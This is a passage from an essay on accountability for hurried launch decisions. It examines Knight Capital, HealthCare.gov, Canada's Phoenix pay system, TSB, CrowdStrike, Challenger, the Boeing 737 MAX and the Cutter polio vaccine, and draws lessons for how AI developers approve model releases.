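| Grok 4, 2025 | None shown; the public report was late | Strong that the report was late; little evidence about the tests before launch | None known |
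| OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Overruling of a warning | Moderate: The New York Times saw messages, but the executives' full reasons are not public | Strong that the breach did harm; weak that haste caused it |

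## Software launches that went ahead without their checks

When ordinary software fails badly enough, a regulator or auditor can often demand the emails and board papers, so outsiders can follow the decision to launch much more closely than in the AI cases. The launches described here are good evidence of how a missing check can separate approval from responsibility. But officials investigated them because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often organisations skip a check without consequences.

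### Signatures that covered something else

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces the loss to a technician's failure to copy new code to one of eight servers. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

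The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code to take part in it. Knight meant the code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the setting activated the new code on the seven updated servers but activated Power Peg on the eighth.

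Power Peg sent a customer's order to the market in smaller pieces, and a counter stopped it once it had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the system without testing Power Peg again, so the eighth server kept trading after filling its customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

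A second technician could have caught the mistake by comparing the servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring this for its order system, although other groups in the firm had written procedures. Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time over several days, but this gave no early warning because the programme the code was written for did not start until 1 August.

Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the trouble began, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made Power Peg run on those as well.

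In the worked example, approvers skip tests because they bear too little of the harm. That doesn't explain Knight's failure, because the firm bore the $460 million loss itself and could have avoided it with a little of a second technician's time. Nothing in the order suggests that anyone weighed the time a check would take against the risk. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after the market opened. It fixed that fault but didn't check broadly whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

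The SEC's market access rule requires the chief executives of brokers that trade directly on exchanges to certify every year that their firms' controls comply with it. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar error.

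Correct wording in the certification would probably not have helped much, because the chief executive signed it once a year for the whole firm, and the faulty installation happened four months after the signing. An approver can honestly certify that a company has a good system for releasing software without knowing anything about the next release.

The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. It censured Knight, fined it $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant, whom Knight could not dismiss without written approval from SEC staff. The order was against the firm alone and does not name the technician, the chief executive or whoever approved the installation. The incident also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better, because prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight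 accounted for over half the trading.

The US government built HealthCare.gov so that people in states without their own insurance marketplace could buy health insurance. Marilyn Tavenner headed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that ran the site. On 27 September 2013, four days before the site opened, she signed its authority to operate, the document that permits a federal computer system to go live. According to the memo she signed, security testing was incomplete and the untested parts posed a high risk. The memo, which members of Congress later raised in hearings, also listed ways to limit the risk, including a dedicated security team and a full security test after the launch.

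This was a fairly good waiver, clearer than anything the vice-president in the invented company signed. It described the missing evidence and the residual risk, set conditions, and named the person who accepted them.

HHS OIG's *HealthCare.gov* (2016), a case study by the health department's inspector general, records that the website's users encountered outages and technical malfunctions at launch and for some time afterwards. People who needed insurance had to wait or keep trying. After repairs, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period, according to HHS OIG's *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Finance* (2016).

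Tavenner's signature made her accountable for only part of the risk. If attackers had stolen applicants' records, Congress would have known to ask her why the site had opened before testers had finished. But the memo did not make her or anyone else responsible for the risk that the site would not work on its first day. She apologised to Congress in October 2013, but as head of the agency she would have had to explain the outages even if she had signed nothing. She stayed in her post until early 2015.

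### A launch that nobody recorded deciding

Canada's government launched its Phoenix pay system in February 2016 without recording the decision to launch, although the project's requirements called for a record. Phoenix replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) found that three executives at Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, had "in effect" decided to launch it. The project's formal documents gave them that responsibility.

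Phoenix's problems began with a budget shortfall. The government had approved $155 million to build and introduce the system, but in 2012 the contractor, IBM, put the cost at $274 million. The department did not consider asking for more money. To stay within the budget, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the ability to process retroactive pay. They also decided not to test some functions, and shortened the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

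The auditors checked a sample of 111 of the 984 functions that the department had identified as necessary for the launch. Thirty were missing from Phoenix. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and the department had not tested them again. It had also never tested the whole system.

A pilot in one department would have shown, without affecting anyone's pay, whether Phoenix worked in practice. The executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. A developer whose gate treats a missing result as a pass could likewise release a model that keeps crashing during its evaluations.

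Organizations outside the Phoenix project tried to warn its executives. Fourteen departments and agencies, including some of the largest, reported significant concerns in January 2016. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how departments manage such projects, had hired the consultancy Gartner to assess whether departments were ready. Less than two weeks before the launch, Gartner reported a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider the report before the launch.

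They did have a favourable review from another firm, S.i. Systems, but they had authority over the reviewers. They helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers concluded that Phoenix was ready, even though they had found serious security risks and no detailed, tested plan for what to do if it failed.

The Deputy Minister, the department's most senior official, heard about the project only through the executives, and so received none of these warnings from an independent source. The executives or their subordinates chaired nearly all of the project's eight oversight committees. The department's internal auditors had planned four audits of Phoenix but carried out none. On 18 February, six days before the launch, the executives told the Deputy Minister that everything was ready and did not mention the significant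 problems they knew about.

The Auditor General of Canada doubted that the executives fully understood how serious the problems were, which makes deliberate deception less likely. They may also have felt they had little choice. The department told other deputy ministers that it lacked the money and pay staff to keep the old system going. It had already moved much of the work to a new pay centre and cut the old service before proving the new one, which made delay harder.

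The consequences fell on public servants, about half of whom had errors in the pay issued on 19 April 2017. By the end of that June, the government's overpayments and underpayments totalled more than $520 million. At a parliamentary hearing in 2018, transcribed by openparliament.ca, a senior official from the department accepted the Auditor General's recommendation and apologized, using the words "deeply sorry". The audit does not name the three executives or report any penalty for them. It identified who made the decision from formal documents and the emails of ten senior executives, but an audit can only recommend changes, and this one's recommendations concerned how departments should run future projects.

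### What TSB's board heard

The British bank TSB had safeguards that Phoenix lacked, including an independent risk team, internal auditors and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. It also had a named risk owner. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers from computer systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a platform built by SABIS, a technology company belonging to TSB's new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. Customers ran into failures in online, mobile and telephone banking almost at once, and branch technology failed too. According to the *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of TSB's two regulators, the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took eight months or more to resolve.

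TSB had first planned the move for November 2017. The bank postponed it, with the support of its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, when it became clear that the platform would not be ready. It announced a new target of the first quarter of 2018 nearly a month before it had finished the new plan, and that plan soon fell behind. In January, TSB's risk team warned that an April launch would depart from three of the principles the bank had adopted to keep the move safe.

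On 18 April 2018, the board received a 972-page memo recommending that the move go ahead. It included written statements from senior executives that their parts of the bank were ready. Only Abarca's statement had a paragraph on SABIS, which had built the platform and would run it. He reported that SABIS had confirmed it was ready, and he added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

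SABIS's confirmation was weaker than that sentence suggested. In a letter of 5 April, SABIS had written that some tests were unfinished but that it did not expect them to cause concern. SABIS itself relied on 85 other suppliers. It considered four of them critical and had asked those four for assurances on 4 April. Three had replied by the next day, and all but one of the four assurances mentioned outstanding tasks or tests. The board's papers conveyed Abarca's confidence in SABIS but did not include the letter, although TSB had stored it in an online data room. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before he signed.

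The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board hired to investigate, concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. According to QA Financial, the firm found that the system had more than 2,000 defects when it went live and that the board had heard about only 800. The firm called Abarca's assessment that TSB was ready "ill-judged" (Williams, 2019, The Independent). It also criticised the board for failing to put some common-sense challenges to the executives.

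TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of the report. It said its directors had acted on a large body of evidence, all of which indicated readiness, including a pilot with more than 1,600 employees and nine successful "dress rehearsals and transition events". The Prudential Regulation Authority later found that TSB had experienced problems with each early transition of services to the platform, such as cash machines and the mobile app, though there was some improvement at the start of 2018. A board told only that a trial succeeded may not learn about problems that occurred during it.

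TSB blamed much of the disruption on its two new data centres, which were set up differently in some respects even though the bank had specified that they should be identical. It accepted that testing both systems might have revealed the problems in time, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. A week after the launch, consultants from IBM (2018) told the board they had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live, though they described their findings as very early hypotheses.

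Before it moved, TSB had to give up its option of keeping a copy of the Lloyds system, and once it had moved, going back was practically impossible. Publishing a model's weights is similarly hard to reverse, although TSB could still repair its new platform.

The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in total, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). The chief executive, Paul Pester, had left in September 2018. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS properly, but it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

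### An update outside the staged rollout

The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. These precautions did not cover the data files Falcon uses to detect new kinds of attack, which CrowdStrike sent to all its customers at once. There is a good reason to send such files quickly, since attackers can strike before a staged rollout reaches everyone.

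On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike update file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, the crashes happened because the file needed 21 pieces of information and the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had worked because they did not use the 21st, and a fault in CrowdStrike's automatic checker let the new file through. The company has since extended staged rollout to these files.

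This bypass was an exemption for a whole category of releases, like the exemptions AI developers make for minor updates. Whoever decided that data files did not need staged rollout had in effect approved the July file in advance. CrowdStrike's analysis explains the technical fault in detail but does not name anyone who approved the file or the exemption. The company's chief executive, George Kurtz, apologised publicly and kept his job.

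Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems for its slow recovery. In May 2025, a judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its claims, including one of gross negligence, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was liable. Even if Delta wins, CrowdStrike as a company will pay the damages, and the case may not reveal who exempted the data files.

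### When a signature changed who answered

Abarca is the only signatory in these cases whom a regulator punished personally. Knight's chief executive had also signed a certificate, but the SEC brought its case against the firm. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, under which banks assign responsibilities to individual executives, allowed the regulator to bring a case against Abarca himself. TSB's documents made him responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and its risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make the bank's services unstable.

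His fine was tiny compared with the harm. The failure cost TSB an estimated £330 million, according to QA Financial. But the fine was about a tenth of his annual income, which is probably enough to make another executive read a supplier's letter more carefully.

The regulator punished Abarca for how he supervised a supplier and for relying too heavily on its assurances, not for the decision to launch. TSB's board had overall charge of the move and delegated the final approval to one of its committees. Freshfields, a law firm, quotes the regulator's warning that senior managers with specialist knowledge must recognise whether a decision is theirs to take. The warning also matters at an AI developer, where few directors could check an evaluation themselves. If the board simply accepts the head of evaluations' opinion, she becomes the approver without anyone having given her that role.

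I think Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits Abarca badly. He took the individual blame for a decision that many people had shaped, but he had real control over the supervision of the supplier. He also knew SABIS unusually well, having run its Spanish company before he joined TSB. I find it more worrying that this experience may have made him too ready to trust SABIS, which is a reason not to make one person both the main contact for a supplier and the main judge of its work.

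The Phoenix case suggests that a signed approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding the right person accountable. The Auditor General could work out who had decided to launch even though there was no signed approval. If the Deputy Minister had signed one on 18 February, it would have pointed to someone who had heard only that everything was ready. A signature identifies the right person only if the signatory knows about the problems and has the power to refuse.

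### Systems with a right answer

These systems differ from AI models in an important way, because they all had specifications to test against. Knight's router was supposed to stop trading once it had filled an order, and a simple comparison of the orders going in and coming out would have shown that it had not. Each public servant's correct pay was a specific amount, so the Canadian government could have run Phoenix alongside the old system and compared the results. TSB's data centres were supposed to be identical, so the bank could have checked one against the other. CrowdStrike's engineers could have checked that the code supplied all 21 inputs the update expected.

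Nobody can write down in the same way what a language model should do with every request. Running the old and new models side by side would not settle much either, since developers release new models because they behave differently. Someone has to judge, for example, how much help with hacking is too much. The person who approves an AI release can therefore make a decision that is defensible on the evidence but wrong, and an investigator will find it harder to show that the decision was unreasonable.

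This difference is smaller when the question is what people did. There is a definite answer to whether the invented company's experts tested the model for ten days and whether the approver had received the report, just as there is to whether a server has the right code. Even without a specification for the model, an investigator can find that someone cancelled a test, hid a warning or signed before the results arrived.

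But someone has to start an investigation. Knight's losses appeared in its own accounts within the hour, and TSB's customers knew which bank had locked them out. The hospital in the invented case might never learn that the intruders had used a model, let alone which one.

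## Launch decisions in spaceflight, aviation and vaccines

A disaster in spaceflight, aviation or medicine nearly always leads to an investigation, because the deaths are public and people can usually connect them to a particular machine or batch. These fields had formal gates long before AI developers did, and NASA had one of the most elaborate. In January 1986 its staff completed the whole procedure and launched the space shuttle Challenger, although engineers who had worked on its booster rockets had argued against the launch the night before. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* records that the shuttle exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

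### The objection that stopped halfway up

NASA approved each shuttle flight in four steps. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, NASA's project managers reviewed those parts, and the results went up to the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, and then to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised its work.

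Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of Challenger's boosters. Cold makes rubber stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs what happened after he and his colleagues heard, on the afternoon of 27 January, that the temperature would fall far below freezing that night. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

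The coldest O-rings on any previous shuttle flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had got past a seal and left soot behind it. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning, and someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had soot behind a seal. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about thirty minutes.

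Boisjoly testified that he and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching, and another vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, signed a fax confirming the recommendation. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

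Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it was not ready. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. This is the change in the burden of proof that Davies describes, and Lund said he did not notice it until several days later.

Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich, although his deputy had advised him to. At about 11:30 that night, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the question was one for his level to settle, that it had been settled there, and that no launch rule had been broken. The commission's chairman asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director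 and the head of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said they had not.

William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard early on launch day that some people at Thiokol had opposed flying below 53°F, but Kilminster's signed fax reassured him. He told the commission that he would have objected had he known that almost all the engineers were against the launch. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported his explanation that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the launch officials. Moore had several inches of readiness papers that never mentioned the O-rings, whereas the vice-president in the invented company was at least given a line about the missing tests.

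Aldrich did receive a different warning, from Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself and was worried about ice on the launch tower. One of its vice-presidents recalled saying that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go-ahead but did not insist that NASA stop. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but it still called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. Like the OpenAI testers who thought a model "felt" slightly off, Rockwell's staff had expressed their doubt in a way that allowed an approver to hear it and still go ahead.

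### Normalization of deviance

The simplest explanation is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, the commission believed that managers knew or should have known of the hazard, and failed to tell their superiors or act promptly. Plenty of evidence supports this explanation. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". During the dispute, Mulloy said something to the effect that Thiokol's new limit might delay the launch until April. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer.

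The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find this kind of misconduct, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that this was the problem. In a process she called the normalization of deviance, engineers found unexpected damage and formally acknowledged a higher risk. They then studied the evidence and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each successful flight made the damage look more normal, and the next decision started from the new standard.

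The Rogers Commission documented many such steps. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned one to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Managers later accepted a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches because tests indicated that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Further tests raised that limit to 0.125 inches. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, so only the backup ring held back the gas.

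The leak test itself blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and engineers knew that gas came through such holes. Thiokol nevertheless recommended raising the test pressure, because at low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, and NASA agreed. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. People at both organisations were trying to make the test a more reliable gate, and could justify each change.

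The two accounts disagree partly over what counts as breaking a rule. In July 1985 Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle because of the failed nozzle ring, which meant the problem had to be addressed before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Vaughan found that such waivers, which look like violations to an outsider, were a normal part of NASA's procedure. But the procedure also required managers to report constraints to Aldrich's level, and the commission found that nobody had. Five days before the launch, staff wrongly marked the problem as closed, so it did not come up as an open constraint in the final review. Thiokol had requested the closure while its engineers were still working on a solution. The employee who drafted the request told the commission that it was "because I was asked to do it."

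Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the simpler one. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the damage in detail and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. People hiding a known danger would hardly have given that briefing. Her account explains the last night less well. Thiokol's engineers had stopped treating the damage as normal and said so, but they were overruled by managers who had heard every argument. Thiokol's managers also had reason to please NASA, their customer.

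Her account does not excuse the people involved, though readers sometimes think it does. A forum could still reasonably ask Mulloy why he kept waiving a constraint without telling his superiors that it existed. An AI developer can come to accept more risk in the same way if it raises its limit for risky behaviour slightly each time a new model exceeds it and nothing bad happens.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

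The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees act as "authorized representatives", checking Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. There is a good case for delegation, because the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check every part, and the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its maker. Flying also became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated this work.

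The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The plane had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 189 people on the Lion Air flight and 157 on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, 346 in all, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

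*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report by the committee's Democratic majority staff, describes how warnings failed to reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that a pilot would react within four seconds. Authorized representatives were supposed to represent the FAA inside Boeing, but their careers depended on the company. The staff found that at least four of them knew about the pilot's slow response and that none of them had told the FAA.

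Michael Teal, the chief engineer on the project, told the committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how long the test pilot had taken. Like Moore at NASA, he had the authority to stop the project but lacked the facts that might have led him to do so.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five factors the committee blamed: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation" by the delegated staff, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports that the committee also accused the FAA of "oversight lapses and accountability gaps".

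The criminal case was narrower and concerned what Boeing told a separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing wanted as little training as possible because airlines did not want to pay for simulator sessions. It had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and then extended it to much lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group about this change. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of its training report, and many pilots had never heard of it.

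According to the same agreement, other Boeing employees had told other FAA staff about the change. The FAA officials who judged whether the plane was fit to fly therefore knew about it, but those who set the training did not. The problem of many hands can therefore affect a regulator as much as a company, and a developer cannot assume that telling one office informs the whole agency.

### One acquittal and a dismissed charge

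The only person prosecutors tried over the 737 MAX was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the plane. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. The jury decided only that prosecutors had not proved their case, so the verdict does not contradict Boeing's admission about its pilots. But it meant that no individual was convicted of the deception Boeing had admitted.

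Forkner fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than Abarca did at TSB. He had neither designed nor approved MCAS, and he could not have delayed the plane by himself. But he was the one who dealt with the training group, so prosecutors had his messages.

The case against Boeing itself lasted much longer. The 2021 agreement would have let the company avoid prosecution if it behaved well for three years. Two days before that period ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and in May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms, and in 2025 prosecutors proposed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion.

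O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but held that he had no power to refuse it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). Although Knight Capital's software error killed nobody, the SEC had given the company much less freedom over its consultant.

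Prosecutors justified the settlement by saying that Boeing would escape any further punishment if a jury acquitted it. Forkner's acquittal makes that fear reasonable. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 of the victims' families supported the deal and that the company deeply regretted the crashes. Other families wanted a trial. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, said after a hearing that there would be no "meaningful accountability" without one (quoted in Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*).

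Those families lost in March 2026, when an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had not violated their rights. Their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now found it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

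Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that by 1 September 2026 a $444.5 million fund for the estates of the crash victims was about to start paying, with about $1.3 million for each person who died. In a civil trial that summer, an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger, a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Compensation on this scale gives a manufacturer a strong reason to be careful, but it does not oblige anyone to explain why four authorized representatives kept quiet.

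### A vaccine licensed in an afternoon

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that a large trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had succeeded. A government advisory committee met that afternoon and recommended licences after about two and a half hours. Oveta Culp Hobby, the health secretary, approved them the same day.

She had good reason to hurry, because polio struck mainly in summer and a delay of a few months would have left children unprotected for another season. Tens of thousands of Americans caught it in a typical year. Delay cost money in the worked example, but here it would probably have led to deaths, so a careful approver could not have assumed that waiting was the safe choice.

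But the trial had tested vaccine made under stricter conditions than the licences required. Manufacturers killed the virus with formaldehyde, and for the trial they had to produce consecutive batches with no live virus. The licences dropped that condition. Cutter Laboratories in California could throw away a batch in which it found live virus and release the next one, without telling the government. Each test covers only a sample, so a manufacturer whose process often fails will sometimes produce a bad batch that passes.

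Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had found that samples of Cutter's vaccine paralysed monkeys. She told her superiors, but the advisory committee recommended the licences without hearing of it. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting polio in children who had just received Cutter's vaccine, and the company withdrew it on 27 April.

Estimates of the harm differ. Time's *Medicine*, a report on a later trial, counted eleven deaths, and 125 people who caught polio through close contact with vaccine recipients. Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher, reported ten deaths and 164 cases of permanent paralysis in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005. He attributed half the deaths and most of the paralysis to infections spread by vaccinated children. Such counts depend on which cases investigators attribute to the vaccine. Doctors also suspected a second company,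 Wyeth, but according to Time nobody found live virus in its product.

Hobby resigned that July, and the director of the NIH, William Sebrell, left the same summer. Hobby said she was leaving because her husband was ill, though people often describe both departures as consequences of the disaster. The public learns very little about a decision from the resignation of an official who gives a private reason for leaving.

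The fullest public examination of Cutter's conduct came in a lawsuit brought by the parents of two paralysed children. The jury sat for 27 days and added a written statement to its verdict, which the California Court of Appeal's *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960) records. The jurors wrote that Cutter "was not negligent either directly or by inference". They still held the company liable because, by selling the vaccine, it had implicitly guaranteed that the product was fit for its purpose, and the vaccine had caused polio. The children and their parents received $147,300 in all.

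The jurors seem to have disliked this result. According to Time, they thought the law of warranty "extremely harsh" and accepted expert evidence that the testing methods were more to blame than Cutter. Those methods met the government's requirements, and the vaccine's printed directions said so. The appeal judges noticed that the directions left out the word "minimum", which the government had used to describe its requirements.

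Cutter argued on appeal that strict liability would discourage companies from developing new medicines. The court replied that this might be a good argument if the vaccine had merely failed to work, but it carried little weight when the vaccine had caused the disease. AI developers would probably make the same argument, and under the court's distinction it would be stronger for a model that gives a useless answer than for one that helps somebody break into a hospital.

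In Gottsdanker, two families received compensation without having to prove that anyone was careless, and 44 other claimants were preparing lawsuits. But the government, which had set the inadequate standard, was not a defendant, so nobody from the licensing committee had to justify that afternoon's decision to the jury.

### What happened to the people and the institutions

In all three cases, someone inside the system with technical standing knew of the danger before the harm occurred. The warnings came from rocket engineers, a test pilot and a government scientist. They stopped with people who had the authority to pass them on and believed, or found it convenient to believe, that the matter was settled.

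The approvers faced fairly light consequences. Moore and Aldrich could truthfully say that nobody had told them about the warning, and the commission largely accepted this. Mulloy and Lucas, who had known more, left NASA within the year. Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. Not knowing about the warning was an approver's best protection, although nobody has shown that Moore or Aldrich chose not to know.

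Institutions faced greater consequences than individuals did. Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee but kept the booster contract. Boeing paid billions of dollars, and Cutter paid damages even though it had not been negligent. NASA and the FAA had to change their procedures, and NASA had to do so again after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

### Why the inquiries could reconstruct these decisions

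The investigators had an advantage over anyone looking into an AI release because they could obtain documents written before the disaster and question the people who wrote them. The Rogers Commission used engineers' memos, the charts from the teleconference, Kilminster's fax and NASA's database of open problems. The House committee spent 18 months on hearings, documents and interview transcripts, according to AirInsight (2020). Doctors traced polio cases to numbered batches of vaccine, and in many of the children the paralysis had begun in the injected arm.

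Even so, the Challenger inquiry depended on Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued against the launch. He told the commission that the teleconference had taken place, according to the Online Ethics Center. The formal readiness papers would not have revealed it. McDonald had also told NASA's managers that night that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the launch. Unlike the managers he warned, he was thinking before the launch about having to account for the decision, as Bovens hoped officials would.

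The most important part of the launch decision is also the least documented: the half-hour discussion that Thiokol's managers held with the line muted. Everything known about it comes from people who were in the room and later had reputations to protect, and they differ on how much pressure they felt. NASA's managers also differ about a call earlier that afternoon. Reinartz's deputy heard a recommendation to delay, but Reinartz heard only questions. Investigators could compare these memories because there were so many witnesses. If two executives at an AI developer discussed a release alone and wrote nothing down, an inquiry would have much less evidence.

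### Hurried launches that went well

Like the software failures, these cases cannot show how dangerous it is to hurry, because nobody holds an inquiry into a hurried launch that succeeds. If organisations hurried 900 of 1,000 launches, and 1% of launches failed whether hurried or not, about ten would fail, and about nine of those would have been hurried. Someone who read only the ten inquiries would find haste in 90% of the disasters, even though haste had not made failure more likely.

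Haste probably does make a difference, but showing that requires an argument from how tests work or a comparison of failures with successes, not just a collection of disasters. The same caution applies to suppressed warnings, because engineers on complicated projects raise many concerns and most of the launches they worry about turn out fine. The six earlier flights for which Mulloy issued waivers all returned safely. Boisjoly is known outside NASA largely because Challenger was lost.

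The managers in the Challenger teleconference made this mistake themselves when they judged whether cold damaged the O-rings. They looked only at the temperatures of the seven flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F with no visible pattern. When the commission added the 17 flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

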